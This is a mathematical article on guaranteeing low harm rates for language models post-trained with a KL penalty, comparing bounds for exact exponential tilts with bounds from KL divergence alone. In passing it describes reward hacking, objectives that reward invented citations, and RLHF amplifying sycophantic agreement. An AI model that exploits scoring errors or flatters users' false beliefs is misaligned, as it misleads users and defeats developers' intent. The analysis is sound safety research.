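# Harm guarantees for exponentially tilted policies and for arbitrary policies within a KL bound

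## Base distributions, exponential tilting and harm

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and the user sees one response drawn at random from it. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, then adjust it in post-training so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores may come from a model fitted to human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), a rule that checks the final answer, or a second language model acting as judge. Many post-training methods also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

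The penalty is useful for safety. If the starting model almost never produces some harmful output, and the penalty keeps the new model close to the starting model, then the new model should almost never produce that output either. How far this holds depends on how the developers obtained the new model and on what "close" means, and in some cases it can be calculated.

The base distribution, P, is the starting model. The harm event H is a set of outputs that the system must avoid, and the base harm rate p is the probability of H under P. P need not be good at its task. Likewise, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses "trusted" only to mean that a policy avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue. The paper also describes a base model that imitates trusted people who never take a certain action. If uncertainty leads the imitator to give that action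 a small probability, a new policy can match the imitator exactly and still sometimes take the action. So p has to be the harm rate of the model itself, not of the people it learned from.

The objective, r, gives every output a score, and selection favours outputs with higher scores. It is usually a stand-in for what the developers want, and it can be wrong about harm in ordinary ways. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied models that agree with a user's false belief. If the people who compare responses tend to prefer agreement, a reward model fitted to their choices scores agreement highly, and training against it makes agreement more common. They found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried.

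Errors on rare outputs are harder to notice. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy model with one good output and many bad ones, where the base rarely produces a bad output and the objective mistakenly rewards the bad ones. If the bad outputs have a total probability of one in a million, a true value of −1 and an objective score of +1, then the objective's average error over samples from the base is two in a million. An audit of typical outputs would miss this error, but strong enough selection would still move nearly all of the probability onto the bad outputs.

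### Density ratio and KL divergence

A system might answer a medical question in one of three ways. It gives a plain answer with probability 0.90, a longer answer with probability 0.09, and an answer that cites an invented reference with probability 0.01. The invented reference is the harm event, so p is 0.01, which is far too high for a serious guarantee but keeps the arithmetic simple. A training procedure then produces a new distribution Q, which gives these answers probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, respectively.

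The density ratio of an output x is Q(x)/P(x), or how many times as likely x is under the new distribution as under the base. Here the three ratios are 0.89, 1.67 and 5. Since no output is more than five times as likely as before, no set of outputs is either, so the largest ratio bounds the increase in probability for any choice of H.

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, with the average taken under the new distribution:

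$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

For the medical example this gives 0.80 × ln 0.89 + 0.15 × ln 1.67 + 0.05 × ln 5, which is −0.094 + 0.077 + 0.080, or about 0.063 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The order of the two distributions matters, because averaging under P instead gives KL(P‖Q), which is 0.044.

Later arguments rely mostly on two properties of KL divergence. The first is that it is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. (Since ln u is at most u − 1, the average of ln(P/Q) under Q is at most the average of P/Q − 1, which is at most zero.) The second is that if the divergence is finite, Q gives zero probability to any output that the base P never produces. This follows from the usual convention, stated in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang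 and colleagues, 2026), that the divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an output that has zero probability under P.

A KL bound is much less strict about outputs that are merely rare. In the example, the invented reference became five times likelier, but the divergence is only 0.063 nats. The divergence weights each log ratio by how often Q produces the output, so a large increase in a small probability adds little to the total.

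### The exponential tilt

Post-training with a KL penalty aims to maximize

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P),$$

the expected objective minus the divergence from the base, weighted by a positive number β. This weight is the temperature. At a high temperature the penalty dominates and the best Q stays near P; at a low temperature, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, remark, the problem is close to maximizing r with no penalty at all.

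The maximum has an exact formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it using only the fact that KL divergence is never negative, and the argument fits in a few lines. Define

$$T(x)=\frac{P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right],$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take logarithms and solve for the objective: r(x) = β ln(T(x)/P(x)) + β ln Z. Now put this into J(Q). The terms in P cancel, and what remains is

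$$J(Q)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,T).$$

The first term does not depend on Q. The second is zero when Q equals T and negative otherwise. So T is the only optimum, with value β ln Z, and the value of any other distribution is lower by β times its divergence from T. This requires Z to be finite, which is always true if the objective has an upper limit.

T is the exponential tilt of P. Physicists call it the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, and reinforcement learning researchers call it the softmax policy. According to Dymetman, control theorists had the result in this setting by the mid-2000s, and researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Notation differs between papers, so comparing them takes care. Dandapanthula et al. and Shapira et al. write β for the inverse temperature, so a large β in their formulas means strong selection, while Hong et al.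 and Ji et al. write η for the same quantity.

The formula is easiest to read as a statement about pairs of outputs:

$$\frac{T(x)}{T(y)}=\frac{P(x)}{P(y)}\;e^{(r(x)-r(y))/\beta}.$$

The tilt multiplies the base odds between two outputs by a factor that depends only on the difference in their scores divided by the temperature, β. Adding 100 to every score leaves this factor unchanged, as does doubling both the scores and the temperature. The range-to-temperature ratio, Λ, is the highest score minus the lowest, divided by β. The tilt can multiply the odds between any two outputs by at most e^Λ.

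### Lowering the temperature

In the medical example, suppose the objective is a judge that rewards references without checking them. It scores the plain answer 0, the longer answer 0.5 and the answer with the invented reference 1. The table gives the exact tilt at several temperatures.

| Temperature β | Plain answer | Longer answer | Invented reference | Density ratio of invented reference | KL divergence from base (nats) |
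|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 6.1 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.426 | 43 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 94 | 4.22 |
| Towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 4.61 |

At temperature 1, the judge's mistake makes the invented reference 2.5 times as likely as under the base distribution. At 0.2, the invented reference is the most likely answer. As the temperature falls, the longer answer first gains probability, mainly from the plain one, and then loses nearly all of it to the invented reference, which has the top score. The density ratio of the invented reference stops at 100 only because a probability cannot exceed one.

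The limit is less drastic when many outputs share the top score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers a verifier that scores each output 1 or 0. As the temperature goes to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to the outputs that pass. In a small example, five outputs have base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three pass. In the limit, those three have probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and the other two have probability zero. Each passing output's probability doubles because the passing outputs together had half of the base probability. If a verifier passes a tenth of what the base produces, the probability of every passing output, including any harmful one, is multiplied by ten.

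Whether harm rises or falls under a particular tilt depends on how the objective scores H. Shapira and colleagues give the exact change:

$$T(H)-p=\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over harmful outputs and m₀ is its average over harmless ones, both under the base. For the medical example at temperature 1, m₁ is 2.718, m₀ is 1.059 and Z is 1.076, which gives an increase of 0.015, in agreement with the table. An objective that reliably scores harmful outputs lower makes m₁ smaller than m₀, and then selection reduces harm. Comparing ordinary average scores is not enough to establish this, though. The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few harmful outputs with very high scores can raise m₁ above m₀ even when the typical harmful output scores badly.

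The formula is exact, but it depends on the scores of the harmful outputs. These are the hardest scores to get, because harmful outputs are rare and people may not have thought of some of them.

### Harm guarantees

A harm guarantee does not require those scores. It is an upper bound on the probability of H that holds for every objective, or every policy, in a stated class, even if the objective is wrong about H or ignores it. Safety claims often bound the probability of a violation. For instance, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) seeks a context-specific bound on the probability that a system violates a given safety specification. The guarantees discussed here are relative, in that they limit how far selection can raise the probability of H above the base harm rate.

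An early example concerns the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by score and picks at random from the top slice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that choosing from the top 10% has an expected loss of at most 10 times that of the base, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. These bounds follow from the density ratio, since restricting P to a tenth of its probability makes no output more than ten times as likely. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) treats performance as the sum of the explicit reward and an unknown implicit one, and the bound takes the worst case over all implicit rewards on which the base does acceptably. A harm event H fits this scheme if the implicit reward is −1 on H and 0 elsewhere, which makes the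 base's expected loss p.

For systems trained with a KL penalty, there are two natural classes:

- **Exact tilts of a bounded objective.** The class contains every T that comes from the given P and some objective whose range-to-temperature ratio is at most Λ. The objective may be any function at all within that range, including one that gives its top score to H and its bottom score to everything else.
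- **All distributions within a KL limit.** The class contains every Q with KL(Q‖P) at most some number of nats, however the developers arrived at it.

Guarantees for exponentially tilted policies require knowing the temperature and the range of the scores, and assuming that training reached the optimum. Guarantees for arbitrary policies within a KL bound require only the divergence, so they are more tempting to use. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust the temperature β during training to hold the divergence near a target. In that case, knowing the target alone gives little information about Λ.

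Some developers have dropped the KL penalty, including the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, who left it out for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), who cite both teams in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that dropping it risks reward hacking (exploiting errors in the score) when the score comes from a reward model or a judge. In the training runs that *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes, removing the penalty made the variety of outputs collapse and the reward crash. A model trained without the penalty is not a tilt at any known temperature. It can still belong to the second class, policies within a KL bound, if someone measures the divergence.

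A system in either class may be good or bad. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL term a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage from a bad score but does not correct the score.

This example compares the classes using one set of numbers. The base harm rate p is one in a million, so a system that answers a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output daily before any selection. The objective ranges from 0 to 1 and the temperature is 1, so Λ is 1. Nothing else is known about the objective, and it may well give harmful outputs the full score. The exact tilt can raise the harm rate to at most about 2.7 in a million, whereas a KL limit of 0.1 nats alone would allow a harm rate above one in a hundred.

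## Bounding harm for the exact optimum of a bounded objective

Under the exact tilt, the density ratio of an output x is exp(r(x)/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest score that any output can get. The denominator Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the base distribution, so it is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest score. Dividing one limit by the other gives

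$$\frac{T(x)}{P(x)}\le e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}=e^{\Lambda}.$$

Adding up T(x) over all the outputs in H then gives the basic harm bound:

$$T(H)\le e^{\Lambda}\,p.$$

In the running example, Λ is 1 and the bound is 2.72 in a million.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a two-sided version in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. If scores lie between 0 and 1, every density ratio lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). They needed this for a result about learning from preferences, but the lower limit also restricts how much harm selection can remove. Even an objective that gives every harmful output the lowest score can reduce the harm rate in the running example only to 0.37 in a million.

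The argument never uses the definition of H, so the bound covers harms that nobody has listed. When H is unknown, bounding the density ratio at each output is also no looser than bounding the probability ratio over all events. *Privacy-Aware Rejection Sampling* (2021) defines the max-divergence as the logarithm of the largest factor by which any event's probability grows, and equates it with the largest log density ratio.

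### The log-odds form

The basic bound on the probability of harm can exceed 1. In the medical example at temperature 0.1, Λ is 10 and the base harm rate is 0.01, so the bound is about 220. The derivation combined the largest possible numerator with the smallest possible Z, but these cannot occur together because giving H the top score also raises Z.

Odds avoid the problem, because Z cancels:

$$\frac{T(H)}{1-T(H)}=\frac{\sum_{x\in H}P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{x\notin H}P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\le e^{\Lambda}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

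In words, the log-odds of H rise by at most Λ. Solving for T(H) gives

$$T(H)\le\frac{p\,e^{\Lambda}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Lambda}},$$

which is below 1 whenever p is. Equality holds when the objective gives its highest score to everything in H and its lowest score to everything else. Since some objective reaches the bound, nobody can improve it using only p and Λ.

For the medical example at temperature 1, the log-odds bound is 0.0267 and the exact harm rate is 0.0253. The gap comes from the longer answer, which scores 0.5 and takes some of the probability. At temperature 0.1, the bound is 0.996 and the exact rate is 0.939. In the running example, H is so rare that the two bounds differ by less than two parts in a million, and the simpler one is good enough.

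The same mathematics appears in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the distribution of a program's output. The exponential mechanism, a standard tool in that field, picks outputs with probability proportional to the exponential of a score. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, describe the mechanism by the width of the interval that contains all the log density ratios. For a tilt this width is Λ. Knowing only that every ratio lies between exp(−Λ) and exp(Λ) would allow a width of up to 2Λ, and the log-odds could then rise by as much as 2Λ. The worst case in their analysis has two outcomes, like the split between H and everything else.

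*Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) explains why the narrower interval matters. An output gains nearly the full factor only if its score rises and all the other scores fall, in which case the other outputs keep almost exactly their old probabilities. In the worst case of the running example, the harm rate nearly triples while each harmless output loses less than two millionths of its probability, so comparing typical outputs before and after training would not reveal the change.

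A different limit is more informative for common events. *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound from *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) to control how far one training update can move a model's predictions. In the present notation, the bound implies that no event can gain more than tanh(Λ/4) in probability. With Λ equal to 1, that is 24.5 percentage points, and an event with a base probability of 0.38 can gain that much and reach 0.62. This limit could be useful for a widespread fault such as sycophancy, but it is too loose to help with a one-in-a-million harm.

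### A tighter bound from measured quantities

The factor exp(Λ) covers the worst objective in the class. Anyone who has the actual objective and the actual tilt can usually do better. The starting point is the logarithm of the tilt formula,

$$\ln\frac{T(x)}{P(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{\beta}-\ln Z,$$

which Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses as a training target. Averaging both sides under T turns the left side into the KL divergence:

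$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,P)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_T[r]}{\beta}-\ln Z.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Z. At the highest-scoring output the result is

$$\ln\max_x\frac{T(x)}{P(x)}=\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,P)+\frac{r_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_T[r]}{\beta}.$$

This is an equality, and the lowest score does not appear in it. The first term is the average log density ratio under the tilted policy. The second is how far the log density ratio of a top-scoring output exceeds that average, so it is zero if the tilted policy always scores the maximum.

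In the medical example at temperature 0.2, the divergence is 1.67 nats and the mean score under the tilt is 0.584. The second term is (1 − 0.584)/0.2 = 2.08. The sum is 3.75, so the largest density ratio is exp(3.75), or about 43, which matches the exact calculation. The factor exp(Λ) is 148.

The improvement in the running example depends on how the base distribution's scores are spread. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tilted policy has a mean score of 0.582 and a divergence of 0.041 nats from the base. The largest ratio is then exp(0.041 + 1 − 0.582), or 1.58, so the harm rate is at most 1.58 in a million instead of 2.72. If nearly every base output scores 0, the ratio rises towards 2.72.

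A rougher version of the bound needs no samples from the tilted policy. By Zhang's identity for the normalizing constant, the log of the largest ratio is (r_max − E_P[r])/β minus KL(P‖T). The divergence is never negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound that depends on the base policy only through its mean score. With evenly spread scores, this bounds the ratio by exp(0.5), or about 1.65, which is close to the exact value. At low temperatures the dropped term is large, so the bound becomes very loose.

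Both versions need the true r_max, not the highest score in a sample, because a rare harmful output that nobody has sampled may score higher. If the scoring function has a built-in cap, that cap can be used as r_max.

### Pass/fail scoring

Let q be the probability that the base passes a 1-or-0 verifier on a given prompt. Dymetman works out the pass rate μ under the tilt:

$$\mu=\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

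The log-odds of passing rise by exactly 1/β, so the log-odds bound holds with equality when "pass" replaces H. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for text-to-image models.

All passing outputs have the same score, so the tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, μ/q. The pass rate μ cannot exceed 1, so this factor is at most 1/q at any temperature.

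If the base passes 10% of the time on a prompt, then by Dymetman's formula, raising the pass rate to 90% takes a temperature of about 0.23. Each passing output becomes 9 times as likely, while exp(Λ) is 81. At temperature 0.05, Λ is 20 and exp(Λ) is about 485 million. Multiplying this by a base harm rate of one in a million gives a bound of 485, which is useless for a probability, and the log-odds form gives 0.998. The actual density ratio is just under 10, so the harm rate is at most 10 in a million even if every harmful output passes, and it falls below the base rate if every harmful output fails.

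The guarantee is weakest on difficult prompts. If the base model passes once in 10,000 attempts, a passing output can become 10,000 times as likely, and a harm rate of one in a million can reach 1%. The calculation therefore needs the pass rate on each prompt, because a benchmark average would hide the prompts where this factor is largest.

The limit of 1/q also depends on training reaching the exact tilt, which some models cannot represent. Dymetman optimized a toy model of three-symbol sequences in which the third symbol could depend only on the second. The verifier required the first and third symbols to match. The base model passed about 35% of the time, so the exact tilt could not have made any sequence more than 2.9 times as likely. At temperature 0.1, the optimized model gave 97% of its probability to one sequence, the same symbol three times. The three sequences of that kind had a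 combined base probability of about 0.18, so this one became more than 5 times as likely.

### Costs, prompts and repeated use

Some harms are worse than others, and a yes-or-no event does not capture this. Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying the cost of each output by its density ratio and averaging under the base gives

$$\mathbb{E}_T[c]=\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[c\,\frac{T}{P}\right]\le e^{\Lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

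If the base causes an expected loss of 0.2 cents per query, the tilt in the running example causes an expected loss of at most 0.54 cents per query. The realised density ratio can replace exp(Λ) here too. The log-odds form also holds for losses between 0 and 1, with the expected loss in place of p.

The cost must be nonnegative, because otherwise positive and negative costs could cancel in the expectation under the base. Suppose one output has cost 1, another has cost −1, each has a one-in-a-million probability under the base, and all other outputs have cost 0. The base's expected cost is zero, so the bound of exp(Λ) times that cost is also zero, but a tilt that favours the output with cost 1 has a positive expected cost.

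A language model has a separate base distribution for each prompt, and the derivation applies to each one. Only score differences within a prompt matter, so scoring easy prompts higher than hard ones does not increase Λ. If the prompts come from a fixed distribution, averaging the inequality over them bounds the average harm rate by exp(Λ) times the base model's average.

A base with a low average harm rate can still have a much higher rate on some prompts. For example, the base might be harmless except on one prompt in a thousand, where it causes harm once in a thousand answers. Its average harm rate is then one in a million, but the tilt's bound on the bad prompt is 2.7 in a thousand, and that is the bound that applies to a user who sends that prompt repeatedly. A guarantee against users who choose their own prompts needs a base harm rate that holds on every prompt.

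By the union bound, the probability that at least one of n answers is harmful is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, whether or not the answers are independent. With a base rate of one in a million on every prompt, that sum is at most 2.72n in a million. A thousand queries therefore have at most a 0.27% chance of producing any harmful output. The bound guarantees a chance below 1% for up to about 3,700 queries, compared with 10,000 for the base. At a million queries the bound is 2.7, which is too large to constrain the probability but still limits the expected number of harmful outputs.

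### Errors in the objective

These steps don't require the scores to be right, so the bound also holds for a reward model with flaws nobody has found, as long as its scores stay in the stated range.

The range must be that of the function used in training. If the intended objective runs from 0 to 1 but the fitted reward model produces scores from −10 to 10, then Λ at temperature 1 is 20, not 1. The range also depends on any bonus or penalty that developers add to the score. For example, the learning algorithm of Ji and colleagues adds a bonus to the estimated score of little-tried actions. This bonus can exceed 1, but the algorithm clips the sum to between 0 and 1 before tilting, so the range stays at 1.

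A mistaken objective can raise harm by a larger factor relative to the policy that the correct objective would have produced than relative to the base policy. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, note that the tilts of two objectives with scores between 0 and 1 can differ by a factor of up to exp(2/β). In the running example, the objective that penalizes harm most strongly lowers the harm rate to 0.37 in a million, and the one that rewards harm most strongly raises it to 2.72 in a million, which is higher by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The base policy therefore limits the harm from a mistaken objective, but the mistake can remove all the safety that the correct objective would have added.

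### Temperatures and reward scales in published training runs

With a base harm rate p of one in a million, exp(Λ) times p is below 1 only if Λ is below 13.8. For scores that span a range of 1, this requires a temperature above 0.072. Most published values for language models are well below that.

Many of these training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β for tasks with checkable answers. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) compared 0.04 with 0.02 for a model that classifies security weaknesses in Python code and got better results with 0.02. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used 0.01.

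Values near 0.001 are also common. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 0.001 for its first reinforcement learning stage, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same value for its GRPO baseline. In *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), 0.001 did better than 0.04 on three of four groups of tasks, and 0.04 made training unstable. *Through the Valley* (2025) uses 0.0001 and also states its reward scale, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so Λ is 10,000.

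Other runs have no KL penalty. *AGPO* (2026) tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.0005 and 0 and recommends 0. *DeepTool* (2026) and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also set the coefficient to 0. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* used rewards of −2 for a missing answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a correct one. With this reward range of 3, the same guarantee would require a temperature above 0.22.

Of these values, only 1 passes the test, and *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* used it as a deliberately extreme setting. The table gives the bounds for scores from 0 to 1 and a base harm rate of one in a million. Its last column is the exact density ratio of a passing output under pass/fail scoring.

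| Temperature β | Λ | exp(Λ) × p | Base harm rate needed for exp(Λ) × p below 1 | Density ratio if the base passes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0000027 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| 0.04 | 25 | 72,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3 × 10³⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 10⁴²⁸ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 10⁴³³⁷ | about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ | 10 |

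No test could establish a base harm rate as low as 10⁻⁴³⁴, so at the usual temperatures a guarantee for the exact tilt has to come from the realised density ratio. With pass/fail scoring, that ratio depends on the base policy's pass rate on each prompt.

Reading β off a list of settings is not always enough. The list often also includes a sampling temperature, commonly 1, which controls how the model draws its words and is unrelated to the KL penalty. GRPO also rescales the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes how it subtracts the mean reward of the group of responses and divides by the standard deviation. The gap between pass and fail doubles if half the responses in a group pass, since the deviation is then 0.5, and more than triples if a tenth pass.

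The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually puts the KL penalty directly in the training loss, whereas older methods subtract it from the reward. A penalty in the loss is not rescaled with the rewards, so the effective Λ is larger than the value computed from the raw scores. At temperature 1 and a 10% pass rate, Λ would be about 3.3 and the bound would be 28 in a million. At temperatures of 0.04 and below, the bound is already useless without rescaling, and rescaling loosens it further.

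Developers may also change the reference model during training. The DeepSeek-R1 team replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. Ackermann and colleagues point out that if each round of training reaches its optimum, round i ends at the policy that would be optimal for the original reference at temperature β/i. Λ therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the running example, ten rounds raise Λ from 1 to 10 and the bound on the harm rate from 2.7 in a million to 2.2%.

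## Comparing with the bound that KL divergence alone gives

An evaluator who cannot compute Λ may still have a value for the KL divergence between the trained system and its base. That value also gives an upper bound on the harm rate, but for rare harms this bound can be thousands of times looser than the one computed from Λ.

### The worst case within a KL limit

Let K be the limit in nats, and let Q be any distribution with KL(Q‖P) at most K. We want to find how large the harm rate q = Q(H) can be.

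The answer depends on H only through the base harm rate p. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) give a short proof in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, which studies how much a classifier's error rate can rise when its data change. For any Q within the limit, they replace the density ratio on H by its average there, q/p, and the density ratio outside H by its average there, (1 − q)/(1 − p). This leaves the harm rate unchanged. The divergence is the average under P of u ln u, where u is the density ratio. Because u ln u is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that the replacement cannot increase the divergence.

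So only two outcomes matter, H and everything else, and the constraint becomes

$$d(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\le K.$$

The left side, the binary KL divergence, rises steadily from 0 at q = p to ln(1/p) at q = 1. If K is below ln(1/p), the worst case is the single value of q above p at which the two sides are equal, which can be computed with a root-finder. If K is ln(1/p) or more, a policy within the bound can cause harm with certainty. For a base harm rate of one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8 nats.

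*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) finds the same threshold in a different problem. The paper looks for policies that perform well even if the environment differs from its model by up to a set limit on KL divergence. Once the limit reaches the logarithm of one over the smallest positive transition probability, the worst environment within that limit always moves to the worst possible next state.

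The worst-case distribution multiplies the probability of every harmful output by q/p and that of every harmless output by (1 − q)/(1 − p). In the medical example, the trained distribution had a divergence of 0.063 nats and gave an invented reference 5% of the time. Averaging the density ratio over the two harmless answers changes their probabilities from 0.80 and 0.15 to 0.864 and 0.086, which restores their ten-to-one ratio under the base and lowers the divergence to 0.041 nats. Raising the probability of the invented reference, with that ratio fixed, until the divergence returns to 0.063 nats brings it to 6.2%, the highest probability that this divergence allows.

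For rare harms there is a simple approximation. Written out, the equation for the worst case is

$$K=q\ln\frac1p-h(q)+(1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-p},$$

where h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q). If K stays fixed while p goes to zero, q must also go to zero, since otherwise the first term would grow without limit. The last two terms then vanish, which leaves

$$q\approx\frac{K}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

The approximation shows the trend but is too low to serve as a guarantee. At K = 0.125 nats and p = one in a million, it gives 0.90%, while the exact worst case is 1.45%. The difference comes from h(q), which shrinks slowly.

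A safe formula follows from an inequality in *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026), which states that d(q‖p) is at least q(ln(q/p) − 1). Setting this lower limit equal to K and solving for q gives

$$q\le\frac{K}{W\!\left(K/(e\,p)\right)},$$

where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of u ↦ u eᵘ, which standard numerical libraries include. For the same K and p this gives 1.46%. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) has a bound that needs only a pocket calculator. In nats, q is at most the larger of 2K/ln(2/p) and e√(2p), which here is 1.72%. It is much looser for very small K, because the second term does not depend on K.

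Because of the logarithm in these formulas, making the base much safer does little to lower the worst case. If the base harm rate falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the bound for an exact tilt also falls by a factor of a thousand, but the worst case within 0.125 nats falls only from 1.45% to 0.84%. Lowering that worst case to 2.7 in a million would require a base harm rate of about 10⁻¹⁹⁹⁷⁷.

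### The KL divergence of a tilt

A fair comparison needs a KL limit large enough to include every exact tilt with a given range-to-temperature ratio Λ. A limit of Λ²/8 nats is sufficient.

The proof starts from the formula for the divergence of a tilt, KL(T‖P) = E_T[r]/β − ln Z. Multiplying T(x) by exp(−r(x)/β) gives P(x)/Z, and these values add up to 1/Z. Hence −ln Z is the logarithm of the average of exp(−r/β) under T, and

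$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,P)=\ln\mathbb{E}_T\!\left[e^{-(r-\mathbb{E}_T[r])/\beta}\right].$$

The exponent on the right has mean zero under T and stays within an interval of width Λ. Hoeffding's lemma states that for any such variable the logarithm of the average exponential is at most Λ²/8, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,P)\le\frac{\Lambda^2}{8}.$$

The lemma has a short proof, which considers the logarithm of the average exponential of s times the variable, as a function of s. At s = 0, the function and its slope are both zero. Its second derivative at s is the variance of the variable under a distribution tilted by s. A variable confined to an interval of width Λ is never more than Λ/2 from the midpoint, so its variance is at most Λ²/4. Integrating this bound twice from 0 to 1 shows that the function is at most Λ²/8 at s = 1.

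In *Online Discrete Optimization in Social Networks in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, Raginsky and Nedić (2013) prove a more general version, in which both distributions are tilts of the same base and Λ is the range of the difference between their scaled objectives. The version above is the case where one objective is constant, since tilting by a constant does not change P. They use the general version to show that a decision rule changes little from one round to the next.

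For small Λ the limit of Λ²/8 is nearly exact, but for large Λ it is generous. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, give the largest possible divergence for a given range of log density ratios:

$$\frac{\Lambda}{e^{\Lambda}-1}+\ln\frac{e^{\Lambda}-1}{\Lambda}-1.$$

At Λ = 1 the maximum KL divergence is 0.123 nats, compared with the bound of 0.125 from Hoeffding's lemma. At Λ = 5 it is 2.42, compared with 3.125, and at Λ = 10 it is 6.70, compared with 12.5. An objective with only two values attains the maximum, but only if the set that gets the top score is fairly common under the base policy. At Λ = 1 that set has a base probability of 34%, which the tilt raises to 58%.

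### The two bounds side by side

The table uses a base harm rate of one in a million. The third column gives a bound on the harm rate of any exact tilt with the given Λ. The fourth gives the largest harm rate of any distribution within Λ²/8 nats of the base. The last column gives the Λ that a tilt would need to reach that larger harm rate.

| Λ | KL limit Λ²/8 (nats) | exp(Λ) × p | Worst case within the KL limit | Ratio of the two bounds | Λ needed to reach the KL worst case |
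|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 250 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.45 × 10⁻² | 5,400 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 3.125 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.27 | 1,800 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 0.022 | 0.92 | 42 | 16.3 |

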